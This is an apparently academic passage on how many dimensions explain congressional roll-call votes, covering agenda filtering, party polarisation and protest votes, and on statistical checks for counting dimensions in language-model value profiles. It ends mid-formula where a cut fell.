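A roll-call record contains only the questions that someone allowed onto the floor. Members of the House introduced 6,632 bills in 1993–94, and most never came to a vote. Committees can block bills, and floor time is scarce. *The Strategic Construction of the Legislative Agenda* (Bussing, 2021) emphasises that the majority party controls how the House divides that time among bills. Party leaders have a reason to avoid questions that split their own members, which are the questions most likely to need a second dimension.

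There is also a theoretical reason to expect this kind of filtering. When members disagree along several dimensions, a majority can form to overturn almost any decision, and another majority can then overturn the replacement. Rules that let committees or parties decide what comes to a vote, and in what form, can stop this cycle. In 1992 the political scientist James Snyder calculated that, with such filtering, a well-chosen single dimension would correctly classify 78–87% of floor votes even if members differed along two to four dimensions. Studies of Congress find about the same percentage.

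Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, used cosponsorship to look behind the filter. Members can cosponsor a colleague's bill long before any vote, with less pressure from party leaders. The researchers ran NOMINATE on cosponsorship records for 3,303 bills in the 1993–94 House and 3,152 in the 1995–96 House, and on the 1,094 and 1,321 roll-call votes held in those Houses. They looked for dimensions that raised APRE by more than 2%.

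Cosponsorship had four dimensions that passed the 2% threshold in the first House and three in the second. Talbert and Potoski count floor voting as one-dimensional in both, which slightly exaggerates the contrast. The second dimension of floor voting also passed the threshold, so by the same rule floor voting should have two dimensions.

They examined four cosponsorship dimensions in detail. The first is party. The second runs from crime and foreign affairs to civil rights, the third from support for farming to environmental protection, and the fourth concerns taxes and spending. The third cuts across parties. Democrats from poor, rural Southern districts were at one end, where a typical bill supported peanut prices. Republicans such as Christopher Shays of Connecticut were at the other end, along with bills to abolish price supports for peanuts, honey and sugar.

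The evidence is stronger for the first and third dimensions than for the second and fourth. Members' positions in the two Houses correlated at 0.76 on the first dimension and 0.70 on the third, but only at 0.32 on the second and 0.34 on the fourth. Features of members' districts, together with their party and committees, explained 43% of the variation on the third dimension and 10% on the second. Farming and the environment therefore look like a real and lasting division.

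Cosponsorship also differs from voting. The average bill had only about 15 cosponsors, and a member who didn't sign may have opposed it or never read it. Some of the extra dimensions could therefore reflect which subjects members pay attention to. Talbert and Potoski reply that such specialisation would still show how issues are organised before they reach the floor. They do not know whether the drop in dimensions comes from leaders choosing certain bills or from members trading votes.

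Democratic leaders could not keep a division over the 2009 health care bill off the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi needed nearly every Democrat's vote, and about 40 moderates threatened to block the bill because they thought it might let public money pay for abortions. Pelosi had to allow a vote on an amendment to prevent such funding, and 64 Democrats supported it. As Ringenberg notes, they included Dave Obey and Jim Oberstar, two committee chairmen who were liberal on most other issues. Without that vote, the record on the bill would have shown little of their disagreement with the party.

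Leaders can also limit amendments. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House long considered most appropriations bills under open rules, which set no advance limits on the amendments members could offer, but increasingly used restrictive rules from 2013 onwards. A later study like Crespin and Rohde's might therefore find fewer dimensions even if members disagreed just as much.

The number of dimensions in a voting record is not good evidence for the number in legislators' opinions. Poole and Rosenthal's claim is about voting, though, and a score that summarises votes can be useful without describing every private disagreement. The first dimension is also still the main one before bills reach the floor. It correlated with party at 0.79 and 0.85 in the cosponsorship data, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 in the votes.

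### Legislatures with weak parties

The Confederate House of Representatives took most of its rules and committees from the US House but had no party system, so comparing the two helps show what parties contribute. *Examining the Bonding Effects of Party* (Jenkins 1999) compared them during the Civil War and found that in the Confederate House, members' estimated positions predicted their votes much less well and were less stable over time.

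A legislature losing a war may be unusual, so comparing two neighbouring states in peacetime is more convincing. Kansas elects its state senators by party, while Nebraska's single chamber has no party labels on the ballot and does not organise itself by party. Wright and Schaffner (2002), in *The Influence of Party*, found that candidates' answers to policy questionnaires fell along much the same left–right line in both states, with Democrats on one side and Republicans on the other. Votes in the Kansas Senate followed that line, but votes in Nebraska mostly did not. Politicians whose opinions fit fairly well on one dimension can therefore cast votes that do not.

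Changes in party discipline may have a similar effect within the US House, though the evidence is less direct. Talbert and Potoski suggest that cosponsorship lost a dimension in 1995–96 because the new Republican majority kept its members in line. Moser and colleagues think the fall in consistency in 2011–12 may have come from new members elected with the Tea Party movement, who were willing to vote against their leaders. They also mention the rival explanation that this House voted more often on energy, the environment and defence.

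Party pressure can also vary with the type of vote. Ringenberg's results suggest that in the Clinton years the parties held together on procedural votes even when the subject divided them internally, but that members returned to their own positions on votes that changed a bill's content.

When parties are weak, votes may become harder to predict without forming three or four clear dimensions. This happened in the US Congress while the Whigs were collapsing, when even ten dimensions fitted the votes poorly. One dimension describes the votes in such a chamber badly, and adding more may hardly help.

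### A method that finds more dimensions

Heckman and Snyder (1997), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes*, analysed the same kind of votes as Poole and Rosenthal. In their model, the probability of a yea changes in a straight line with a member's position, whereas in NOMINATE it follows a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. The straight line makes it possible to find the dimensions quickly by factor analysis. Leibon, Pauls and colleagues (2011), in *Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data*, report that this approach usually needs at least five dimensions.

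Part of the difference may come from applying a straight-line method to yes-or-no data. Imagine ten legislators on a line who never make errors. Four votes divide them after the second, fourth, sixth and eighth member. One dimension explains every choice, but the correlations between the votes are uneven:

| | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
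| Vote 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Vote 3 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Vote 4 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1 |

If a single factor produced these correlations, each would be the product of two loadings, so the correlation of votes 1 and 2 times that of votes 3 and 4 would equal the correlation of votes 1 and 3 times that of votes 2 and 4. The two products are actually 0.375 and 0.167, so factor analysis needs a second factor even though the data have only one dimension. The horseshoe pattern is a similar problem, in which a bend in one dimension looks like a second dimension.

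The two sides also set different standards for what counts as a dimension. Talbert and Potoski report that members' coordinates from the two methods generally correlate above 0.9, and conclude that the dispute is mainly about how much evidence a dimension needs. House members made nearly half a million individual choices in 1993–94 alone. With that much data, a statistical test can detect a factor that changes very few predictions, while a rule based on the gain in fit would discard it.

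Leibon and colleagues think both sides are partly right. They grouped legislators who vote alike, subtracted what the groups explained, and searched the remainder for new groups, repeating this until only noise was left. In the Senate of 2003–04, the first round produced a single line based on party, and the second divided senators by issue. In the Senate of 1963–64, the groups did not fit on one line even in the first round. Their model classified votes better than both NOMINATE and a six-factor version of Heckman and Snyder's model. Some improvement is expected, because their model gives each legislator a separate weight for every group.

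The choice between the methods matters little to someone who only wants to know where members stand on the main dimension. The extra factors matter more to a researcher who wants to understand the votes that the main dimension doesn't explain.

### Protest votes

In November 2021, six left-wing Democrats in the House, known as the Squad, joined conservative Republicans in voting against a bipartisan infrastructure bill. They did so to keep their bargaining power over a larger bill on childcare, health care and climate, not because they objected to spending on roads and bridges.

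A one-dimensional model can't represent far-left members who vote in protest against a bill to the left of the status quo. In such a model, every nay on that bill should come from someone to the right of the cutting point, so a far-left member's nay shifts their estimated position to the right. After enough protest votes, NOMINATE places the member near the middle, as a compromise between many left-wing votes and some apparently right-wing ones. It ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Squad, as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the House of 2019–20.

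Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, add a correction for individual votes:

P(yea) = Φ(α + βθ + γ)

Here θ is the member's position, α and β describe the bill, and Φ turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%. The new term, γ, applies to one member on one vote. If γ were unrestricted, the program could use it to fit every surprising vote, so each nonzero γ carries the same penalty, whatever its size. As a result, the program corrects only votes far outside the member's usual pattern. When Seo and colleagues tried a penalty that grew with the size of the correction, most of the original bias remained.

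The corrected method was tested on simulated votes by 395 legislators on 1,455 bills. Four Democrats with extreme positions each had up to 80 votes reversed. With 80 reversals, the ordinary method placed these four more than 0.6 too far to the right, while the corrected method placed them within 0.2 of their true positions. With no reversals, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

In the real House, the correction moves members at both ends. The scores below run from 0 for the most liberal member to 1 for the most conservative.

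| Member | House | Ordinary method | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | 2019–20 | 0.475 | 0.032 |
| Ilhan Omar (Democrat) | 2019–20 | 0.430 | 0.020 |
| Cori Bush (Democrat) | 2021–22 | 0.486 | 0.005 |
| Thomas Massie (Republican) | 2019–20 | 0.755 | 0.989 |
| Matt Gaetz (Republican) | 2019–20 | 0.696 | 0.926 |

An earlier article listed 13 roll calls from 2019–20 on which Squad members probably cast protest votes. The method detected nine of them. On the other four, enough other members also voted unexpectedly that the Squad's votes did not stand out.

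The method identifies votes that don't fit the line, but it can't show why a member cast them. A second dimension, perhaps separating supporters of the party leadership from its opponents, could produce the same votes. When Seo and colleagues fitted two dimensions, the second accounted for some of the protest votes, and the corrections changed members' estimated positions less. They recommend the one-dimensional version for studying protest as a tactic and the two-dimensional version for testing whether the votes reflect a distinct preference.

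They also found that the correction hardly changed the position of the median member of the House. They take this as indirect support for the method, reasoning that members protest when it will not affect the outcome. This support is weak because a Democrat who moves from 0.475 to 0.032 is to the left of the median both before and after, so almost any correction of this kind would leave the median unchanged. Protests can also come close to changing outcomes. In May 2021 a bill to fund security at the Capitol passed by 213 votes to 212, with three Squad members voting no and three voting "present".

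The stable median does support the case for a single dimension, however. Most members' scores barely change, and a researcher can usually ignore the problem when predicting which side will win a vote, though not when measuring how left-wing Ocasio-Cortez is.

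## How can two polarised parties make many dimensions look like one?

Poole and Rosenthal's answer to Koford assumed that members of Congress are spread evenly across the policy space. In a polarised Congress, most Democrats are close to one another and far from most Republicans. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks simulated legislatures with a gap like this and found that NOMINATE, the standard method for estimating members' positions from votes, can indicate a single dimension even when fifteen independent dimensions generated the votes.

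### Simulated parties that move apart

Each simulated legislature has 101 members, about as many as the US Senate, in parties of 51 and 50. Each member has an ideal point in a space of 1 to 20 dimensions. A single dimension might represent the overall left-right divide, while each of fifteen might represent a narrower subject such as crime, civil liberties or national security. Within a party, members' positions on each dimension follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their positions on different dimensions are unrelated.

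The researchers moved the parties up to 7 standard deviations apart on one to four of the dimensions and kept the parties' averages the same on the rest.

For each vote, the computer picked a proposal and a status quo at random. Members voted for whichever was closer to their ideal point, with some random error. Each legislature held 5,000 votes. From those that were not nearly unanimous, the researchers drew 525, the average number of roll calls per Congress in the Senate between 1945 and 2010. No leader chose what came to a vote or pressed members to support the party, so the parties differed only in what their members wanted.

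Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks ran 3,600 of these simulations and analysed the votes with W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE. They compared the fit, measured by APRE, with the fit for real Senates.

When there was no gap between the parties, one dimension explained the votes less well as the true number of dimensions rose. The results resembled those for real Senates only when the true number was between one and three. So in an unpolarised legislature, a good fit in one or two dimensions is evidence that there are few dimensions.

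As the parties moved apart, one dimension fitted increasingly well, and the gain from adding a second, third or fourth fell towards zero. This happened whether the true number of dimensions was one, four, seven or fifteen. At a distance of 3, the results were already within the range for real Senates. The researchers concluded that the estimated number goes to one as polarisation increases, regardless of the true number. The effect was noticeably weaker when the parties differed on only one dimension.

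### The arithmetic behind the effect

Several of these findings also hold for principal component analysis, where the effect is easy to calculate by hand. If there are fifteen independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each party, and the parties have the same average on every dimension, the total variance is 15 and the first component accounts for 1/15 of it, or 7%.

Now move two equal parties 4 apart on four of the dimensions, so that their averages are at −2 and +2. Each party average is 2 from the average of the whole chamber, which adds 2² = 4 to the variance. These four dimensions now have a variance of 5 each, and the other eleven still have 1 each:

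total variance = 4 × 5 + 11 × 1 = 31

The four separated dimensions have also become correlated. A member with a high position on one of them probably belongs to the party with high positions on the other three. Across the whole chamber the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8, although it is zero within each party. PCA therefore merges the four into a single component, which runs from the centre of one party to the centre of the other. The distance between the centres is

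√(4² + 4² + 4² + 4²) = 8

Each party is 4 from the middle of this line, so the variance along it is 1 + 4² = 17. The first component accounts for 17/31, or 55%, of the total variance, and each of the other fourteen has a variance of 1, or 3% of the total. Members still disagree as much as before within their parties on all fifteen dimensions, but an analyst who saw these percentages would probably keep only one component.

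More generally, if the parties are a distance D apart on k of the fifteen dimensions, the first component's share is

(1 + kD²/4) / (15 + kD²/4)

| Distance between parties | First component, one dimension separated | First component, four separated | Second component, four separated | First component, one party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 13% | 26% | 5% | 7% |
| 4 | 26% | 55% | 3% | 7% |
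| 6 | 42% | 73% | 2% | 7% |

The second column shows why a gap on a single dimension has less effect. These figures do not include the effect of chance, which would make the first component somewhat larger in a chamber of only 101 members. The calculation applies to any table whose rows form two distant blocs, as language models from two developers might.

A similar calculation works for votes. Suppose the parties are 4 apart on four of fifteen dimensions, each vote's cutting line points in a random direction and passes midway between the parties, and members vote without error. Knowing only each member's party, one can then predict about three-quarters of the choices, compared with half by guessing. Most of these votes concern all fifteen dimensions to some extent, but nearly all also divide the parties somewhat.

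The size of the gap between the parties in the real Congress therefore matters a great deal. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks say that the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the war, had a gap similar to a distance of 3 or 4 in their simulations. But they measured the real gap along NOMINATE's first dimension, which probably combines every dimension on which the parties differ. In the simulations, a distance of 3 on each of four dimensions makes a gap of 6 along the combined line. A combined gap of 3 or 4 would need a distance of only 1.5 to 2 on each dimension, and at those distances the first component explains 19–26% of the variance. So the simulations probably exaggerate the effect for 1959–60. This objection is weaker for recent Congresses, in which the parties are much further apart.

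### Analysing each party separately

As a remedy, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks propose running NOMINATE on each party separately, so that the distance between the parties adds no variance. In the fifteen-dimensional example, the first component's share then returns to 7%.

They tested this on the same simulated votes. Within each party, the fit hardly changed as the parties moved apart, and one or two dimensions fitted well only when the true number was small. They concluded that the method approximates the true number even under strong polarisation, but they found one small bias. With four true dimensions, adding the fourth helped less as the parties separated, so an analyst might count three.

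They then analysed Democratic and Republican senators separately for each Congress from 1945 to 2010. They dropped votes on which fewer than 2.5% of a party's members were in the minority, and required more than fifty usable votes for each party. The separate parties showed very little of the whole Senate's trend towards one dimension, and may even have needed slightly more dimensions in recent Congresses than in earlier ones.

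The real voting record looked more like simulations with five dimensions and parties moving apart than like those with one dimension. The researchers do not present this comparison as a formal test. It is better evidence about the trend than about the number of dimensions, because an error that affected every Congress equally would change the number but not the trend.

The result also suggests another reason why civil rights moved onto the first dimension. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal attributed the move to civil rights becoming a dispute about redistribution. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks think the parties taking opposite sides may have been enough. Abortion, too, joined the first dimension only once it divided Democrats from Republicans. Members' views on race or abortion need not have become more closely related to their views on taxes.

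### Problems with the within-party test

In the simulations, votes that split a party come up at random, but leaders in Congress have reasons to avoid them. In *Agreeing to disagree* (2008), the political scientist Frances Lee sorted Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 by subject. She found that the subjects that had divided the parties most in earlier years took up a growing part of the agenda, which contributed to the rise in party-line voting. The splits that still reach the floor may not be representative of the disagreements within a party. If leaders let members disagree publicly only about farming, for example, the party would appear to have one internal dimension however many it really had.

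Some of the disagreement within a party may also be noise. If party determined how members vote, apart from occasional random defections, one dimension would explain the whole chamber well and each party badly, roughly as in the Senate data, but there would be no hidden dimensions to find. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because members' positions are consistent over time, even relative to others in their own party. That consistency rules out pure noise, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions the consistent disagreement has.

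The simulations also hold the spread within each party constant as the two parties move apart. If real parties became more uniform at the same time, random errors would account for a larger share of their remaining internal disagreement. One dimension would then fit each party less well, even though no new dimension had appeared. Protest votes make this worse, because a party analysed alone has less ordinary disagreement to outweigh them.

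A more polarised Congress also leaves less disagreement within each party to analyse. In *Vote studies*, a report for the news organisation Roll Call, Lesniewski and Kelly found that majorities of the two parties opposed each other on 85.3% of roll-call votes in 2025, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. Senate Republicans voted together an average of 96% of the time on these votes, so many of the votes would show little or no disagreement among them.

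### Parties as teams

The simulated parties disagree about policy on at least one dimension, but real parties may oppose each other even when they agree about policy. Lee (2009) argues in *Beyond Ideology* that many fights in the Senate come from competition for power, on matters where liberals and conservatives generally agree. A president's success or failure affects how the public sees the president's party, so the other party has a reason to resist whatever the president proposes. Senators also use good-government measures and floor debates to embarrass their opponents. Votes like these fit the first dimension well simply because they put the parties on opposite sides.

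Historians describe the two parties in the Congresses of 1876–1896 as offering few alternatives on national policy. Lee (2016), in *Patronage, Logrolls, and “Polarization”*, reports that majorities of the parties nevertheless opposed each other on 65% of House votes and 70% of Senate votes, compared with 55% and 59% in 1993–2013. Many of the earlier conflicts were over disputed elections, government jobs and military pensions.

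NOMINATE's first dimension correctly predicts 79% of members' choices on votes about political office and patronage in that period, and 80% on all other votes. A dimension that measured only beliefs about policy should predict the first kind of vote less well. But the comparison would be stronger with APRE, which corrects for lopsided votes.

Defenders of NOMINATE point to differences within a party. McCarty (2016, *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE*) accepts many criticisms of the scores but thinks critics often overstate the practical importance of these flaws. The scores explain a significant part of how Republicans differed from one another on a set of measures that a Republican administration had proposed, which party membership alone could not explain.

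In the fifteen-dimensional example, the gap between the parties accounts for 16 of the 17 units of variance along the first component, and differences within the parties account for the remaining 1. A member's score on this component therefore mostly reflects their party, but also partly reflects how moderate they are. We can't tell from the votes alone why the gap exists. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks point out that a shared ideology connecting many issues would produce the same pattern as members acting as a team on some of those issues.

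### Summarising votes or recovering their causes

Even when analysing one party, the researcher has to decide whether another dimension is worth adding. W-NOMINATE has no formal test for this, and extra dimensions can always explain more of the votes. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks therefore call the choice of how many dimensions to use a judgement about how much of the voting record to treat as random.

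Testing the model on hidden votes removes part of this problem. In *The Structure of Political Choices*, Marble and Tyler (2021) hid a tenth of senators' individual votes from 2005–06, fitted models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. A one-dimensional model predicted nearly 90% of them correctly, about 20 percentage points more than a model that ignored senators' positions. Models with two or three dimensions did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount.

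This makes it unlikely that one dimension fits well only because the analyst chose a generous standard. But Marble and Tyler pooled the two parties, and a gap between parties helps to predict hidden votes just as it helps to fit known ones. That leaves few errors for a dimension that matters only within the parties to correct. They accept that the positions may combine ideology, party and pressure from constituents, and don't claim to have separated these causes. For their purposes, they consider it enough that the model predicts behaviour.

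Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks agree that one or two dimensions predict much of what members do, but they object to treating the number of dimensions in a good summary as the number of issues members care about. In the fifteen-dimensional example, one number per member captures more than half the variation, so it is a reasonable summary for many purposes. But it can't predict which members of a party will rebel over an issue on which the parties have the same average position.

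The difference also matters for theories of how Congress works. Many of them rely on the median member, who has as many colleagues to the left as to the right and whose preferred policy can therefore defeat any alternative. This member exists if the policy space has exactly one dimension. Even a very weak second dimension generally removes the median, and many of the theories' results then no longer hold. This could happen even when the second dimension is too weak to improve predictions.

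## How can the number of dimensions in model value profiles be tested?

Researchers who count dimensions in Congress can get the number wrong by pooling unrelated subjects or by mistaking a gap between two parties for a single axis. These mistakes are just as easy to make with language models, and studies of models usually have only a few dozen rows of data, while studies of Congress have hundreds. No single statistic detects every error, so a sound test combines several checks. The order of the checks matters because later ones depend on the researcher's earlier choices.

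### Rows and items

The researcher first decides whether each row of the table is a model, a conversation or a role, since each kind of table may have its own axes. If the rows are models, the researcher must also decide what counts as a separate model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks (standard tests of ability). They kept only one setting of each model, because a model's scores at one setting can nearly be predicted from its scores at another. Near-duplicate rows would have made the table look simpler than it is.

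The choice of items matters even more. Suppose the researcher rescales every item to a variance of 1. The size of a component, which statisticians call its eigenvalue, is then the number of items' worth of variation that it captures. If k items all correlate with one another at r, and with nothing else, they form a component of size

1 + (k − 1) × r

A researcher who writes twenty questions about honesty and two about loyalty has largely decided in advance which one will become a dimension. If the questions on each topic correlate at 0.3, the honesty questions give a component of size 6.7 and the loyalty questions give one of size 1.3, barely more than a single unrelated question would give.

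Asking one question in several slightly different forms has the same effect. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) uses the term "bloated specifics" for factors that arise from artificial overlap between items, such as similar phrasing.

It is better to draw items at random from a pool collected for another purpose, such as real user questions, and to remove near-duplicates before seeing any answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote 20 statements for each of 12 tendencies described in earlier research, such as flattery and needless refusal. This ensures that the questionnaire covers those tendencies, but a different list might have produced a different number of dimensions.

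### Repeated questions

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single answer is a noisy measurement. Suppose the models' true averages on a question have a variance of 1, and each model's answers vary around its average with a variance of 3. With one answer per model, only 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the variance in the recorded answers reflects real differences between models. Averaging 30 answers per model raises this share to 1/(1 + 3/30), or 91%.

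Noise also weakens the correlations used to estimate dimensions. If two such items have a true correlation of 0.6, their measured correlation would be about 0.15 with one answer per item and about 0.55 with 30. With only one answer per item, the analysis can miss real dimensions.

Contreras put every item to each of 25 models 30 times, in a new conversation each time. Some of the repeats should be reworded, because repeating the exact words can't show whether a model would answer a paraphrase the same way. The researcher should average the answers to all versions of an item into one score. Entering the versions as separate items would create a bloated specific, a factor that appears only because several items are nearly the same.

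### How large a component chance can produce

With only 25 models, two unrelated items often correlate by accident, typically at about 0.2 in one direction or the other. A table with 240 items has 28,680 pairs, and PCA picks the combination of items that makes the most of these accidents. Even purely random data therefore have a first component well above 1. For p items and n rows, its size is close to

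(1 + √(p/n))²

Braeken and van Assen give (1 + √(p/n))² as the upper end of the range of component sizes in random data, where n is the number of models and p is the number of items. The formula holds well even for small tables and for scores that don't follow a bell curve. Dividing the size by p gives the component's share of the variance. With 25 models and 240 items, p/n is 9.6 and its square root is 3.10, so the size is 4.10² = 16.8 and the share is 16.8/240 = 7.0%.

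| Rows | Columns | Largest random component | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 models | 240 items | 16.8 | 7.0% |
| 25 models | 24 items | 3.9 | 16.3% |
| 375 rows (15 repeats of 25 models) | 240 items | 3.2 | 1.4% |
| 309,815 conversations | 339 value labels | 1.07 | 0.3% |

In a random table of 25 models and 240 items, the first five components together capture about 30% of the variance, so the same result in a real study of that size would not be evidence of real structure.

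Entering 15 repeats of each model as separate rows appears to cut the noise from 7.0% to 1.4%, but there are still only 25 models. Almost any stable difference between models would then look significant. Contreras avoided this in the factor analysis by weighting each repeat by 1/15, so each model counted once.

Anthropic's conversation data fit the pattern in the last row of the table. The four axes capture 15% of the variation, whereas four random components would capture at most 1.3%, so chance cannot plausibly explain the axes as a group. But many more axes might pass the same test.

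Owen and Wang review a related threshold for how large a real dimension must be for an analyst to detect it. If every item is equally noisy, the dimension's true size must exceed about 1 + √(p/n). In the 25-by-240 table, that is 4.1 items' worth of variation, so a study of 25 models can miss dimensions that matter. The threshold is only 1.03 in the conversation data, so a study of 300,000 conversations can detect dimensions too small to be useful.

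### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, makes the same comparison with random data that match the real table more closely. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe a popular version that works by shuffling:

1. Shuffle each column separately. Every item keeps its own scores, but they no longer belong to the right models, so any correlations that remain are accidental.
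2. Measure the components of the shuffled table, and repeat this with many shuffles.
3. Keep the real first component if it is larger than, say, 95% of the shuffled first components. Compare the second with the shuffled second components in the same way, and stop at the first failure.

Shuffling works for both ratings from 1 to 5 and labels that are present or absent, because it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In an early comparison of five methods on small simulated datasets, parallel analysis was consistently accurate. When it was wrong, it found too many dimensions about 65% of the time.

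Overcounting is a particular risk with very large datasets. In *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), parallel analysis of a large set of measurements of computer programs kept 21 factors, although only five were larger than a single item and the theory behind the measurements predicted six. A test on 309,815 conversations could overcount in the same way.

Parallel analysis can also undercount when dimensions are correlated and have few items each. Braeken and van Assen consider two dimensions that correlate at 0.6, each measured by four items with loadings of 0.4. The first component absorbs most of what the dimensions share, so the second has a true size of 1.10. With 100 respondents, shuffled data would usually produce a second component at least that large. Values such as warmth and encouragement might be separate but correlated, and parallel analysis of a short questionnaire would then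 count them as one dimension.

A single very large dimension causes another kind of undercount, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling destroys the correlations but keeps all the variance, including the variance that the large dimension explained, so later components must exceed a higher threshold to be counted.

In Plisiecki and colleagues' table of 50 models and 45 questionnaires, the third component accounts for 6.8% of the variance. The formula puts the largest random component at 8.4%, so by this comparison the third is hard to distinguish from noise. But subtracting the two larger components first leaves 40.9% of the variance. The largest random component would then be about 8.4% of that remainder, or 3.4% of the original total, which is half the size of the third component.

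Dobriban and Owen recommend this kind of subtraction, but each subtraction lowers the threshold for the next component, so accepting one component can lead to accepting many more. They therefore also raise the threshold, so that the method keeps only components that improve the estimate of the underlying signal. Shadowing remains a problem in practice. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

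Parallel analysis of the 240 items returned 19 factors, which Contreras dismissed as small products of the method. Contreras then compared solutions with five to nine factors on fit, replication and ease of interpretation, and kept five. The comparison included no solution with fewer than five factors, so it can't show that two or three would have done worse.

### Predicting hidden answers

Predicting hidden answers leaves less to the analyst's judgement. *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* (2009) describes a method that hides rows and columns together. With 25 models and 240 items, the analyst might hide five models' answers to 48 items. The other 20 models' answers show how those 48 items relate to the remaining 192, and the five models' answers to the 192 items determine their positions on the dimensions. Combining the two gives a prediction for each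 of the 240 hidden answers.

The analyst fits models with one, two, three or more dimensions, hiding different blocks of the data each time, and chooses the number of dimensions that predicts the hidden blocks with the smallest error. Hiding small blocks tends to lead the analyst to choose too many dimensions, and hiding large blocks too few.

Owen and Wang tested bi-cross-validation on simulated data with factors of known strength. It came close to the best possible choice of the number of factors more reliably than the other methods they compared, including parallel analysis.

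Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a related method on their table of benchmark scores, which was only 23.3% filled in. The error was smallest with two dimensions and rose with more. They also ran a harder test, learning the structure from older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, and two dimensions again worked best. These benchmarks mostly measure ability, so two may not be the right number for values. But the same kind of test on newer models would suit value profiles well, because developers replace their models every few months.

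If the analyst hides Claude Opus's answer to a question but leaves Claude Sonnet's visible, copying Sonnet's answer may predict Opus's well without any general dimension. Hiding the answers of every model from the same developer prevents this.

As with roll-call votes, the analyst should also report how much the predictions improve on a simple guess, here the average score of the visible models on that item. If nearly every model endorses honesty, that average is enough to predict that the next one will too.

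### Tucker congruence

A dimension that reflects something stable should have similar loadings when the analyst divides the data in half and analyses each half separately. The usual measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are the loadings of the same item in the two halves, and the sums run over all items. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are proportional with opposite signs. For example, loadings of 10, 5, −10 and −5 in one half and 9, 6, −8 and −7 in the other give 235/239.8 = 0.98. By the benchmarks in *semanticfa* (2026), values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values above 0.95 mean the two factors count as equal.

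These benchmarks can be too easy to meet. Suppose the loadings of four items are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in one half and 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 in the other. The order of the items by loading is exactly reversed, but the congruence is still 0.94 because all the loadings are positive and of similar size.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people word requests for advice, notes that the benchmarks for congruence are not calibrated against any distribution. It recommends shuffling every column of the data and repeating the analysis to find the congruence expected by chance. For an upper limit, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) split a sample of people into random halves and found average congruences of 0.988 and 0.984 on two personality questionnaires.

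Two halves can contain the same dimensions but with the axes pointing in different directions, so analysts usually rotate one solution towards the other before comparing them. With six dimensions, the rotation can adjust 15 angles, which is enough to hide a real difference. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, the congruences were about 0.99 to 1.00 with and without this rotation, so the rotation did not create the agreement.

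The meaning of a high congruence depends on what the analyst splits in half. Contreras compared the factors from the first 15 answers to each item with those from the last 15 and found congruences of at least 0.957. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so the result shows that random variation in the answers did not create the factors, but not that 25 other models would produce them. Splitting the models would test that, but each half would have only 12 or 13 models.

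Conversation data allow a stronger test because there are enough rows to split and a second collection to compare. However, language models often assign the labels in such data, and their errors could produce a spurious dimension. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* checked for this by having its labelling model apply a stricter standard. If labelling errors had created the factors, this should have weakened them. Instead, the congruence between two separate collections of chatbot conversations rose from 0.81–0.99 to 0.97–1.00, and the number of factors stayed the same.

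### One subject at a time

Pooling votes on many subjects can hide dimensions that matter for only one subject, and pooling questions can do the same. The analyst should therefore repeat the analysis within areas such as medical advice, politics and personal relationships, and check whether the models rank in the same order in each. For example, a model might give blunt feedback on a user's code but gentle feedback on their marriage.

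Smaller tables are noisier, however. With 24 items in an area instead of 240, the first component explains 16.3% of the variance by chance alone, so each area will probably seem to have its own dimension.

Random sets of items provide a baseline for comparing models' positions on medical and political items. The analyst draws many sets of 24 items from the whole pool, estimates the models' positions from each set, and records how strongly these positions correlate. If positions on medical and political items correlate much less than positions from two random sets, the subject affects how the models are ordered. If the correlations are about the same, measurement noise is enough to explain why the order changes.

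### Families of models

Models from the same developer resemble one another, as members of the same political party do. They may share training data, design and training methods, and some are built directly from others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. In a second set of 71 models, two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

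For this reason thirty related models provide less evidence than thirty independent ones. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

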